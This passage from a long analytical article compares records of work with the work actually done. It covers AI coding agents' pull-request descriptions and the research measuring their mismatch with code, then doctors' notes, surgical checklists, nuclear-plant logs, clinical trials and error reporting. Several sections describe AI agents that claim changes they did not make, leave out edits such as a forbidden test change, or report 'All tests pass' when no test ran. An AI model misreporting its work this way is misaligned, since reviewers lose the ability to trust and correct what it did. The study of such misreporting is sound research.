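| The refund test now expects "pending" | The old and new expected results |
| The supplier will stop fixing version 4 | Nothing |
| The 30 seconds is a guess | The number 30 |
| The developer ruled out changes to the tests | Nothing |
| The slow check has not run | Nothing |

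A diff can also prove an agent's statement false, such as "Added tests for refunds" when no test file changed. But the final diff doesn't show approaches the agent tried and abandoned, or anything it did outside the project's files, such as changing a setting on a live server.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* has a rule for work that the diff can't show. An assistant that finds a bug should try to write a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and then build its fix and check that it works. If it couldn't do one of these, it must "say so explicitly". The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

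This rule calls for a disclosure at a specific point in the work, such as the "Not run" line in the example. It covers building, testing and reproducing, so an agent could follow it fully without admitting that 30 seconds was a guess. The guidance also doesn't cover how often assistants comply.

### How often do agents' descriptions contradict their code?

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. All were in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, which are users' marks of interest, and all had been either accepted or closed without acceptance. The researchers gave each description a similarity score, *s*, from 0 to 1:

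*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file part checks whether the file types mentioned in the description changed, so it would penalise a claim about new tests if no test file changed. The task part checks whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. The file part has the largest weight because file types give the most concrete evidence.

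To choose a cut-off score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the code. Their labels agreed closely (kappa 0.892). They flagged every description that scored below 0.61, the value that best separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

The weights make some failures much easier to flag than others. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that fails completely on file types but is otherwise perfect scores 0.6, which is just low enough to be flagged. One that fails completely only on scope scores 0.7 and passes. The file part also covers only the files a description mentions, so an agent that edited a forbidden test without mentioning it would lose no points on that part.

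The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

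The Claude Code figures are based on two flagged pull requests, so they are weak evidence about that agent. The rates also differed by task, from 1.0% for documentation and tests to 4.0% for chores such as routine maintenance.

### How far to trust the 1.7%

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the 600 pull requests they had labelled. About three in four of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it flagged just over half of all the misaligned descriptions (recall 0.548). These values are consistent with a sample containing 42 misaligned descriptions, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, while also flagging eight that were not misaligned.

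Removing the false alarms from the 1.7% and then allowing for the missed cases (1.7% × 0.742 ÷ 0.548) gives about 2.4%. Assuming instead that unflagged descriptions were misaligned as often in the full collection as in the sample (19 of 569) gives about 4.6%. The estimates differ because the researchers chose the sample to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, so flagged descriptions are more common in it than in the full collection. The true rate could be below 2.4% or above 4.6%, and neither estimate counts partially aligned descriptions.

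The differences between agents in the table also describe older versions of the five tools. The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), which used the same collection. The differences may also partly reflect how each tool opens a pull request.

### False claims and understated changes

Gong and colleagues read 974 descriptions, judged 432 of them misaligned or partially aligned, and sorted the problems in those 432 into eight types. Of the 432 descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22.0% understated the change by leaving out significant parts, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

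This doesn't show that agents make false claims twice as often as they omit things. Of the 974 descriptions, 374 were included because the score had flagged them, and the score is better at finding claims about files that didn't change than at finding omissions. Copilot also had 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and in 74.0% of its problem cases the description claimed changes that were missing from the code. For Cursor, Devin and Codex, the most common problem was understated scope, at 52.8%, 41.0% and 41.9% of their cases.

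Some of the false claims may have begun as plans. If an agent opens a pull request with a description of what it intends to do and then fails to save any changes, it leaves a description of changes that don't exist. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A developer would notice an empty diff quickly but would have more trouble noticing one missing change among 20 real ones.

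When an agent deviates from its instructions, understated scope is the greater worry. An agent told to fix one bug might also rewrite a neighbouring function but mention only the bug. If the description is plausible, a reviewer who uses it to decide which files to check has no reason to look for the rewrite.

### Do reviewers notice?

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted pull requests took 55.8 hours on average if they were flagged and 16.0 if they were not. Both associations remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether poor descriptions caused the rejections.

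Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. Projects accepted only eight of its 234 flagged pull requests. Without Copilot, the gap falls from 52 points to about 20, as projects accepted about 62% of the other four agents' flagged pull requests and 82% of their unflagged ones. If many of Copilot's flagged pull requests contained no code, reviewers had nothing to accept, whatever the descriptions claimed. Poor code may also explain some rejections, since an agent that loses track of its task could produce both a bad change and a bad description.

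The extra 40 hours is also weak evidence of extra work for reviewers, because a pull request can wait for days without anyone looking at it. Gong and colleagues describe the 40 hours as wasted time, but the flagged pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others.

### Comparing agents with people

Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, measured how closely each description resembled its diff. They used two models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, to turn each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

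cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity between a description and the code is 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction. With CodeBERT, the average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people; with GraphCodeBERT, it was 0.825 for agents and 0.782 for people. Agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers conclude that descriptions by both generally match the code.

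But the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a bad description would score. The lowest CodeBERT score for any agent pull request was 0.72, and half of the scores fell between 0.91 and 0.96. The researchers don't report how descriptions score when paired with the diff from an unrelated pull request. They also included only pull requests that projects had accepted, which leaves out most of the cases that Gong and colleagues flagged.

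Pham and Ghaleb found a more mixed result in a sample of 647 agent pull requests and 571 human ones. For single commits, they had a model write a message from the diff and compared it with the real message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. They also had the language model GPT-4o rate the messages out of 10, and the median was 4 for agents and 2 for people. By this measure, matching human commit messages is a low standard. Pham and Ghaleb warn, however, that a language model may favour text written by other language models.

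For whole pull requests, which may contain many commits, people did slightly better than agents (median 0.88 compared with 0.86). Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual steps well but summarize them less well. That would matter for deviations, since an agent could record an edited test in a commit message but omit it from the description the reviewer reads.

However, this second measure compares a description with the commit messages rather than the code. If an agent writes "All tests pass" in both places, the two texts become more alike even if the tests fail. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that wrote a poor summary from one that sensibly left out trivial commits.

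### How a false sentence escapes a similarity score

Suppose a description has ten sentences about the payment upgrade. Nine are accurate, and the tenth is "The slow check passed", when the truth is "The slow check did not run". If an embedding behaved like an average of its sentences, correcting the tenth would move it by at most a tenth of the difference between the false sentence and the true one. That difference is small because both sentences are about the same thing. Real embeddings are more complicated than averages, but they also compress a whole text into one list of numbers.

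A more sensitive similarity score wouldn't help with this claim, because the diff contains no trace of the slow check. Similarity scores can detect when a description is about the wrong subject, but the false claims that matter most to the developer usually get the subject right.

Gong and colleagues also tried a small embedding model as an alternative way to detect misaligned descriptions. It flagged 60.0% of all pull requests, but in the labelled sample only about 8% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. A better model might do better, but this one separates good descriptions from bad ones so poorly that its scores are little evidence that descriptions are accurate.

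Studies that check individual claims find many more problems. Yang and colleagues' figure for agents' work reports was 37.24%. Pham and Ghaleb cite earlier work that found invented content in about 20% of generated commit messages. These studies used different material and stricter definitions, so the figures don't contradict Gong and colleagues' 1.7%. To know whether a report contains a false claim, a reader still has to check each claim.

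### Labels for AI assistance

The Linux kernel has also tried requiring people to disclose how they made a change. The first version of its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation required contributors who used an AI tool to add a line beginning "Assisted-by", naming the tool and model version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this in a mailing-list discussion. If a court ruled against a model's maker over copyright, the project could find the affected code, and if a model tended to produce a certain security flaw, developers would know where to look. He couldn't say whether the line would ever prove useful for either purpose.

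By July 2026 several developers wanted to change the rule. One objection was that naming models gave software companies free advertising. Corbet circulated a patch that reduced the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, replied that an agent could easily learn to state what it had been used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have been more informative to reviewers than the model's name. In a related discussion, Brauner (2026) proposed dropping the general rule and letting each part of the kernel set its own.

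Developers also disagreed about why people ignored the rule. Corbet thought many contributors didn't know about it. In another mailing-list exchange, one developer argued that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise, so it penalised those who were honest. Another developer replied that people who concealed their AI use would be penalised too, because maintainers who discovered it would trust them less.

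The kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the label for AI use at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). In the latest development cycle, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes carried it, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. A share of contributors isn't directly comparable with a share of changes, but the label was clearly missing from many changes that should have had it. When a change had no label, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the contributor hadn't used AI, hadn't heard of the rule, or feared a hostile reaction. A blank section in a handover form is ambiguous in the same way.

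Linux creator Linus Torvalds argued that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Attendees at the meeting suggested that people use the cover letter, the introductory email for a set of patches, to describe how they made a patch. Developer Laurent Pinchart wanted a replacement for the label, but Torvalds rejected the idea. On 16 October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the label's removal as a proposal, but the current guidance no longer contains the label.

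Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers have begun using AI to review patches, with several models examining each patch to filter out problems that a model has invented. The review doesn't depend on whether the contributor admitted using AI.

The label recorded which tool a contributor had used, but it would not have revealed an edited test or a skipped check. The current guidance keeps the rule about stating what an assistant couldn't build, test or reproduce. It also forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A person has to review everything the agent wrote, add that line, and take full responsibility for the change.

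## How closely do records of work match the work that was done?

A contributor's "Signed-off-by" line, a nurse's tick and an operator's initials are all records of work that the reader didn't see. Researchers and inspectors have compared such entries with evidence the writer couldn't alter afterwards, such as a video, an electronic door lock's record or a plan published in advance, and have found many entries with no matching work.

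### Emergency doctors' notes

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency doctors in training with what the doctors did. Observers followed them through 180 patient visits at two hospitals, recorded the conversations, and marked each step of the physical examination on a form. The researchers told the doctors the study was about how they carried out examinations and used their time, so that they wouldn't write more careful notes than usual.

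One section of the notes lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the heart and the skin. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed. The typical note listed all 14 systems, although the typical conversation covered only five. In the section on the physical examination, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs.

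Much of the gap in the symptoms section comes from one stock sentence. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. When they ignored those statements, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Electronic records make such text easy to insert, and American payment rules have tied doctors' pay to their documentation since 1995, but the study couldn't measure how much either contributed.

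Doctors mostly did examine the part of the body that the patient had come about. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers did not confirm three of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The false entries were therefore less dangerous than one would assume from the overall percentage. However, if the patient has an earache a month later, another doctor reading the note can't tell that nobody looked in the ear.

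The observers may have missed some of the work. Ten of the 12 were students, who might not notice a check that an experienced doctor makes while talking, and some conversations may have taken place without an observer. But when a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers counted it in the doctors' favour. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data on learning the study's purpose. They cited privacy, but if their notes were less accurate than the others', the published figures overstate the accuracy of doctors' notes.

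At one hospital, assistants called scribes helped write nearly all the notes, while doctors at the other had no scribes. The notes were about equally accurate with and without scribes, so having a second writer doesn't seem to have improved accuracy.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team is supposed to confirm a series of points aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed it to how the hospital had introduced the list.

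Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared videos of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen theatre with the patients' electronic records. A nurse ticks off the checklist's 28 items in the record on behalf of the whole team. The records showed 89% of the items as complete on average, but the researchers counted 47% as complete on the videos.

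This gap exaggerates the number of false ticks, because the researchers scored an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Staff sometimes tested the anaesthetic machine and the patient's oxygen monitor without saying so. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify.

Other discrepancies are harder to explain this way. Nurses recorded a final check in 42 operations, but the videos show one in only 36. They recorded team introductions in 43 operations, but the researchers saw them in only three, although some may have happened earlier. The team confirmed every patient's identity before the anaesthetic, but nurses recorded this in only 39 cases.

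The pattern of ticks suggests that some nurses ticked items as a block. Møller and colleagues divided the operations by how much of the first stage the nurse had ticked. Five items, including the risk of heavy bleeding and the check of the anaesthetic machine, were ticked in all 31 of the fuller records and in none of the other 14. Such an exact match would be unlikely if each tick followed a separate check.

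Vanderbilt University Medical Center's software doesn't let staff continue documenting an operation until they have checked off every checklist item, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports compliance of essentially 100%. The software would produce that figure whether or not the team discussed each item. The forced pause may still be useful as a reminder, but it would take an observer to find out whether staff do the check.

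Audit results also depend on how independent the observer is. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, colleagues audited one another and found 98% compliance. The researchers suspected that this figure was too high, because self-assessments tend to show higher compliance than independent audits.

A hospital can also respond to a low score by fixing the practice itself. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. Among other steps, the hospital adapted the checklist to local needs and clarified what each item meant. Staff had previously expected the surgeon to lead the checklist, though nobody had specified the surgeon's role.

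### Inspection rounds at nuclear plants

Operators at nuclear power plants make rounds, inspecting equipment at set times and logging the results. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security system's record of key cards used at the doors. The operator had marked as "SAT" (satisfactory) some areas that he apparently hadn't entered. *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this case and several others.

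The Oyster Creek plant also found false entries by randomly comparing door records with operators' rounds. The owner of the Millstone plant checked its logs after the news from Seabrook and found that several operators hadn't completed rounds they had recorded. Similar checks at Haddam Neck had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice. A reviewer with only the logs would have had little chance of finding these cases, because "SAT" looks the same whether or not the operator inspected the pump. The final inspector of the Boeing door plug, who checked only signatures, was in a similar position.

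The regulator then had inspectors examine the problem nationwide. NRC's *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993) reports at least one discrepancy between door records and logs at about 30 sites. This number doesn't show how common false entries were, because plants differed in how many areas had electronic locks and in how many log entries they checked.

Door records can show that nobody made a round, but they are much weaker evidence that a round was careless, because an operator who walks through the room without reading the gauge leaves the same record as one who reads it.

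### Deliberate falsehood, habit and template text

Some false entries are clearly deliberate. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia didn't properly follow the procedure for testing part of the system that shuts down the reactor. They then invented the data for the calibration sheet, according to the plant's owner.

Other discrepancies have more ordinary explanations. According to the 1993 letter, some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had made the round. If a colleague made it, the signer's card would be missing from the door record even though he hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Several plants found that operators made a thorough first round in a shift and a much less formal second one. At one plant, operators had to fill in a log even though they couldn't reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to change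 in and out of protective clothing for radiation areas.

A false record requires even less intent when the text comes from a template. If the software has already filled in normal findings, a busy doctor who ignores the form leaves a false claim, whereas ignoring a blank form leaves an omission. She remains responsible for the note because she signs it and could correct it, but the error may come from failing to delete a sentence rather than deciding to write one.

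The right remedy depends on why a record is inaccurate. Dismissing an operator won't fix an impossible schedule, and a shorter template won't stop a technician from inventing data. After the 1992 warning, plants disciplined staff, but some also clarified what a signature meant and checked that operators had enough time for their rounds.

False entries have since recurred at Vogtle. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Proposes $145,000 Penalty for Southern Nuclear Operating Co* (2018) attributes the proposed fine to employees entering data for rounds they hadn't completed. At least 13 operators did this over three months, according to the NRC statement that Paradies (2018) quotes on the website of a company that sells accident-investigation methods. The number of operators suggests a shared habit, though each entry could still have been deliberate.

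The agent that wrote "All tests pass" after running only text searches raises a similar question. Its command log can't show whether the sentence was a stock phrase, a mistake or something closer to a lie. But the log does show that no test ran, and the developer needs to know that before she releases the software.

### Comparing a trial with its registered plan

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers can commit to its outcomes, the results they will measure, by listing them in a public register that dates each entry. The primary outcome is the main one, such as deaths within a year, and secondary outcomes might include days in hospital or blood pressure. Readers can later compare the published article with this list, since nobody could film a whole trial for comparison.

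Without such a list, researchers could measure many outcomes and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a drug has no effect and a trial measures 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a falsely significant result. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers this figure, but an article that presents only the significant outcome would still mislead its readers.

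Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each article with a protocol, the trial's detailed plan, dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the last register entry from before the start. They accepted any change that the article declared, whatever the reason.

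Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes. Of the 97 planned primary outcomes, 19 were missing from the articles and four appeared only as secondary outcomes. Of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The articles also contained 365 outcomes that the trial researchers had added without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials.

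| Journal | Trials | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

The count of new outcomes depends on a disputed rule. Goldacre and colleagues counted each time point as a separate outcome, so a trial that measured depression at three, six and 12 months had three outcomes. In one *BMJ* trial with repeated measurements they counted 21 undeclared outcomes, and the trial's researchers objected that this exaggerated the problem. The rule is reasonable because choosing the month with the best result is also a way of selecting favourable data, but the total of 365 partly reflects how often trials measured the same thing. The missing primary outcomes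 are stronger evidence, since a trial typically has only one or two.

COMPare wasn't designed to show why researchers changed their outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of whether switching outcomes favored statistically significant results. Switching did so in half of the trials, which the reviewers thought was probably an underestimate because they often lacked access to all the measured outcomes.

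### How editors and researchers replied

Some editors defended changes to a trial's plan. Those at *Annals* argued that a planned outcome can turn out to be unsuitable, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a reasonable defence of changing an outcome, but not of leaving the change out of the article. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. Under the version in force at the time, researchers were supposed to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that the journal had never required researchers to comply with CONSORT.

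That journal also said that interested readers could compare the article with the register and the protocol. This took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The journal and *JAMA* both said there was not enough space for all the planned outcomes, although their articles included 116 undeclared new ones.

Editors were more convincing when they criticized the quality of the registers. *Annals* described some entries as vague, outdated or wrong, and one trial had three different sets of planned outcomes across two registers and a protocol from the same period. When a trial has several sets of planned outcomes, its researchers can find one that matches almost any article. The inconsistency is a reporting failure, but it also makes comparing the article with the plan less conclusive.

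In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams whose trials they had criticised. They judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were assessing criticism of their own project, so they weren't neutral, but they published the correspondence for others to check.

One team, which had tested blood-pressure drugs, replied that it had fixed its outcomes before learning which patients had received which treatment. That would make it harder to choose outcomes that favoured a drug, but readers could take this into account only if the article told them that the outcomes had changed. Another team had reported survivors' time in hospital separately from other patients' time to death, because a difference in death rates could distort a combined average. This was a sensible change, but the team explained it in a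 reply to a critical letter, not in the article.

### What the rules ask for now

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updates a guideline first published in 1996. Under item 10 of its checklist, in the fillable copy (CONSORT, 2025), researchers should report important changes made after the trial began, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". The older rule on outcomes, which COMPare applied, didn't mention analyses. Researchers still have to judge which other changes are "important", and the item doesn't specifically mention dropped outcomes.

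According to Goldacre and colleagues, the international guideline on good clinical practice (ICH-GCP) also stresses reporting all planned outcomes and documenting changes. Like a box on a surgical checklist, item 10 can prompt an honest researcher to declare a change she would otherwise have forgotten. But a researcher can also fill it in without mentioning a dropped outcome, and an editor will discover the omission only by comparing the article with the plan.

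## What makes people report their own errors and departures?

Comparing a record with a video or a registered plan reveals only the departures that somebody had time to look for. The rest come to light mainly if the people responsible report them. In a postal survey published in 2006, 98% of 2,637 American and Canadian doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, but when they had to choose what to say, only 42% would state that an error had occurred.

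The 98% comes from a general question about attitudes, which the researchers reported in a companion paper. The 42% comes from *Choosing your words carefully* (2006), in which Thomas Gallagher and colleagues gave each doctor one of four descriptions of a serious error and asked them to choose from a set of scripted statements. Another 56% chose statements that mentioned the harm but not the error.

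MDedge's *Physicians Often Unsure How to Disclose Medical Errors* reports preliminary results on how doctors would tell a patient about an insulin overdose. Just over half (54%) would say "You received 100 units rather than your usual 10 units of insulin." Another 36% preferred "You received more insulin than you needed", which is true but doesn't tell the patient that the dose was ten times too high. An agent that changes a test it was forbidden to edit and reports "a small adjustment" likewise leaves out that the edit was forbidden.

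Doctors were more open about errors that the patient would probably notice. Of those who read about a more apparent error, 51% would mention it explicitly, compared with 32% of those who read about a less apparent one. Other differences between the scenarios may explain part of this gap. If the visibility of the error does affect disclosure, doctors are less likely to disclose the errors that patients depend on them to reveal.

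Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to explain much about whether doctors disclose their errors. According to AHRQ PSNet's *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, doctors' estimates of the risk of being sued did not affect how likely they were to disclose, and two-thirds thought full disclosure reduced that risk. Some doctors may believe that a vague statement counts as disclosure. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a study from North Malaysia, 50.4% of doctors thought they were disclosing errors in hypothetical cases, but only 10.1% met the researchers' definition. The size of that gap depends on how strict the definition was.

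*Most physicians still don't disclose errors* (2007) describes a University of Iowa survey in which nearly every doctor said they would disclose a hypothetical error, but fewer than half had ever disclosed a real one. Some of the others may have had no error to disclose.

### How much harm hospital staff report

Hospitals also ask staff to report harm internally. To find out how often staff do so, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had reviewers examine the medical records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The reviewers found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals which of these their reporting systems had captured.

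HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 40 of 293 events that harmed patients, or about 14%. They had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Harm doesn't always involve a mistake, so the 14% doesn't measure how often staff report their own errors.

Hospital administrators, not staff, gave the reasons for the missing reports, about two years after the events. They thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, for example because there was no visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. A further 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. The listed reasons did not include fear of blame, but administrators may not have wanted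 to mention it to a federal inspector.

None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Training may explain the difference, since falls are a common subject of hospital safety training, but a fall is also much easier to notice than a slowly developing infection.

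HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up published in July 2025, covers patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of 266 harm events and captured 35%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspectors couldn't tell what had happened with the other 16%.

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* calls the drop from 86% to 49% an improvement. But hospitals most often caught the 2018 events through later reviews of medical records or through automated monitoring, so the drop is weak evidence that staff had become more willing to report. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and hospitals couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness.

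In both reports, the largest obstacle was that people didn't classify what had happened as something to report. American drug manufacturers avoid much of this problem because their staff must record every deviation from the written procedure, harmful or not. Hospitals don't have a baseline that simple. The HHS inspector general asked for a list of reportable events in 2012 and for shared definitions of harm in 2025. The agencies agreed to the second request, but the inspector general still marks it as unimplemented.

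### Protecting people who report

People must recognise an event as reportable before they can report it. Christensen (2007), a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, adds in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that they must also see some value in reporting, not fear the consequences, and find the system easy to use. Protected reporting mainly addresses the fear of consequences.

Christensen traces the first American reporting system to December 1974, when an airliner struck high ground on its approach to Washington and 92 people died. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish them, but it can't use a report against them unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

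The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. It can then put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent a report to NASA within ten days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence. These terms give pilots the most reason to report when they think the FAA might find out anyway.

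People can become less willing to report when their reports lose protection. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's regulator to release the contents of pilots' reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

Denmark's parliament changed the law on reporting aviation occurrences in 2001. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that the law requires staff to report occurrences, forbids officials to disclose the reports, and bars the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they report. Over the first two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% compared with the old system. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, about a quarter of them on air traffic control, including many occurrences of a type that had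 previously gone unreported.

The law introduced compulsion, confidentiality and immunity together, so we can't tell from the rise which of them mattered. Two other episodes help a little. The fall after 1997 followed a loss of confidentiality, with no reported change in penalties. Moxon reports in *FlightGlobal* that Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after an airliner abandoned its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them, and controllers' reports fell by half. Prosecution may therefore deter people from reporting even without a penalty.

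Reporting requirements alone seem to have a weak effect. According to Fierce Healthcare, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the events they had captured in 2018, but the hospitals reported only five.

Dekker and Laursen (2007) write that reports increased hugely in every system that became confidential. They cite only a few cases, at least one of which appears to be Denmark's air traffic control, so their claim does not independently support the Danish result.

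### Where protection stops

"Just culture" is the usual name for a policy that spares honest errors but still punishes recklessness, such as flying drunk, even when the pilot reports it. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has published guidance on where to draw that line, based partly on the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*.

Suppose three controllers each clear an aircraft onto a runway that is still occupied. The first misheard a call sign, which is an honest error. The second knew that a vehicle was on the runway and gambled that it would move in time, which is reckless. The third skipped a required check because everyone on that shift skips it when traffic is heavy. His case is harder to classify, because he broke the rule knowingly but did what his colleagues considered normal. The nuclear plant operators who signed for rounds they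 had no time to finish are hard to classify for the same reason.

Cases like the third matter most for reports of deviations, because people often depart from a plan on purpose and for a sensible reason. The fitter who uses 50 mm pipe knows he is departing from the drawing. Under the American terms he would get no waiver because he did it deliberately, even though his workmates urgently need to know. Protection designed for slips may therefore do little for deliberate changes, which fit better under a change-control rule that lets people request or record them openly. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so it's unclear whether it could have any equivalent protection.

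### Why a higher error count can be a good sign

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital drug errors is the best-known evidence that fear affects what people report. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes it in detail. Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. In a separate survey, 159 of 289 staff answered questions about their unit and its nurse manager.

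Units that rated their managers more highly had more recorded errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their rank correlation with ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74. The association remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

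Edmondson's explanation is that a recorded error rate combines two quantities:

recorded errors = actual errors × share of errors that someone records

If one ward makes 100 errors a month and records 10% of them, while another makes 60 and records 40%, the first will record 10 errors and the second 24. The second ward would look more than twice as dangerous, even though it makes fewer errors.

The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, which is what we would expect if good managers mostly affected what people were willing to say. With only eight units, though, the difference could easily be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was also not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate actual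 errors from detected ones, so the study doesn't show that open units were safer.

### Objections to protected reporting

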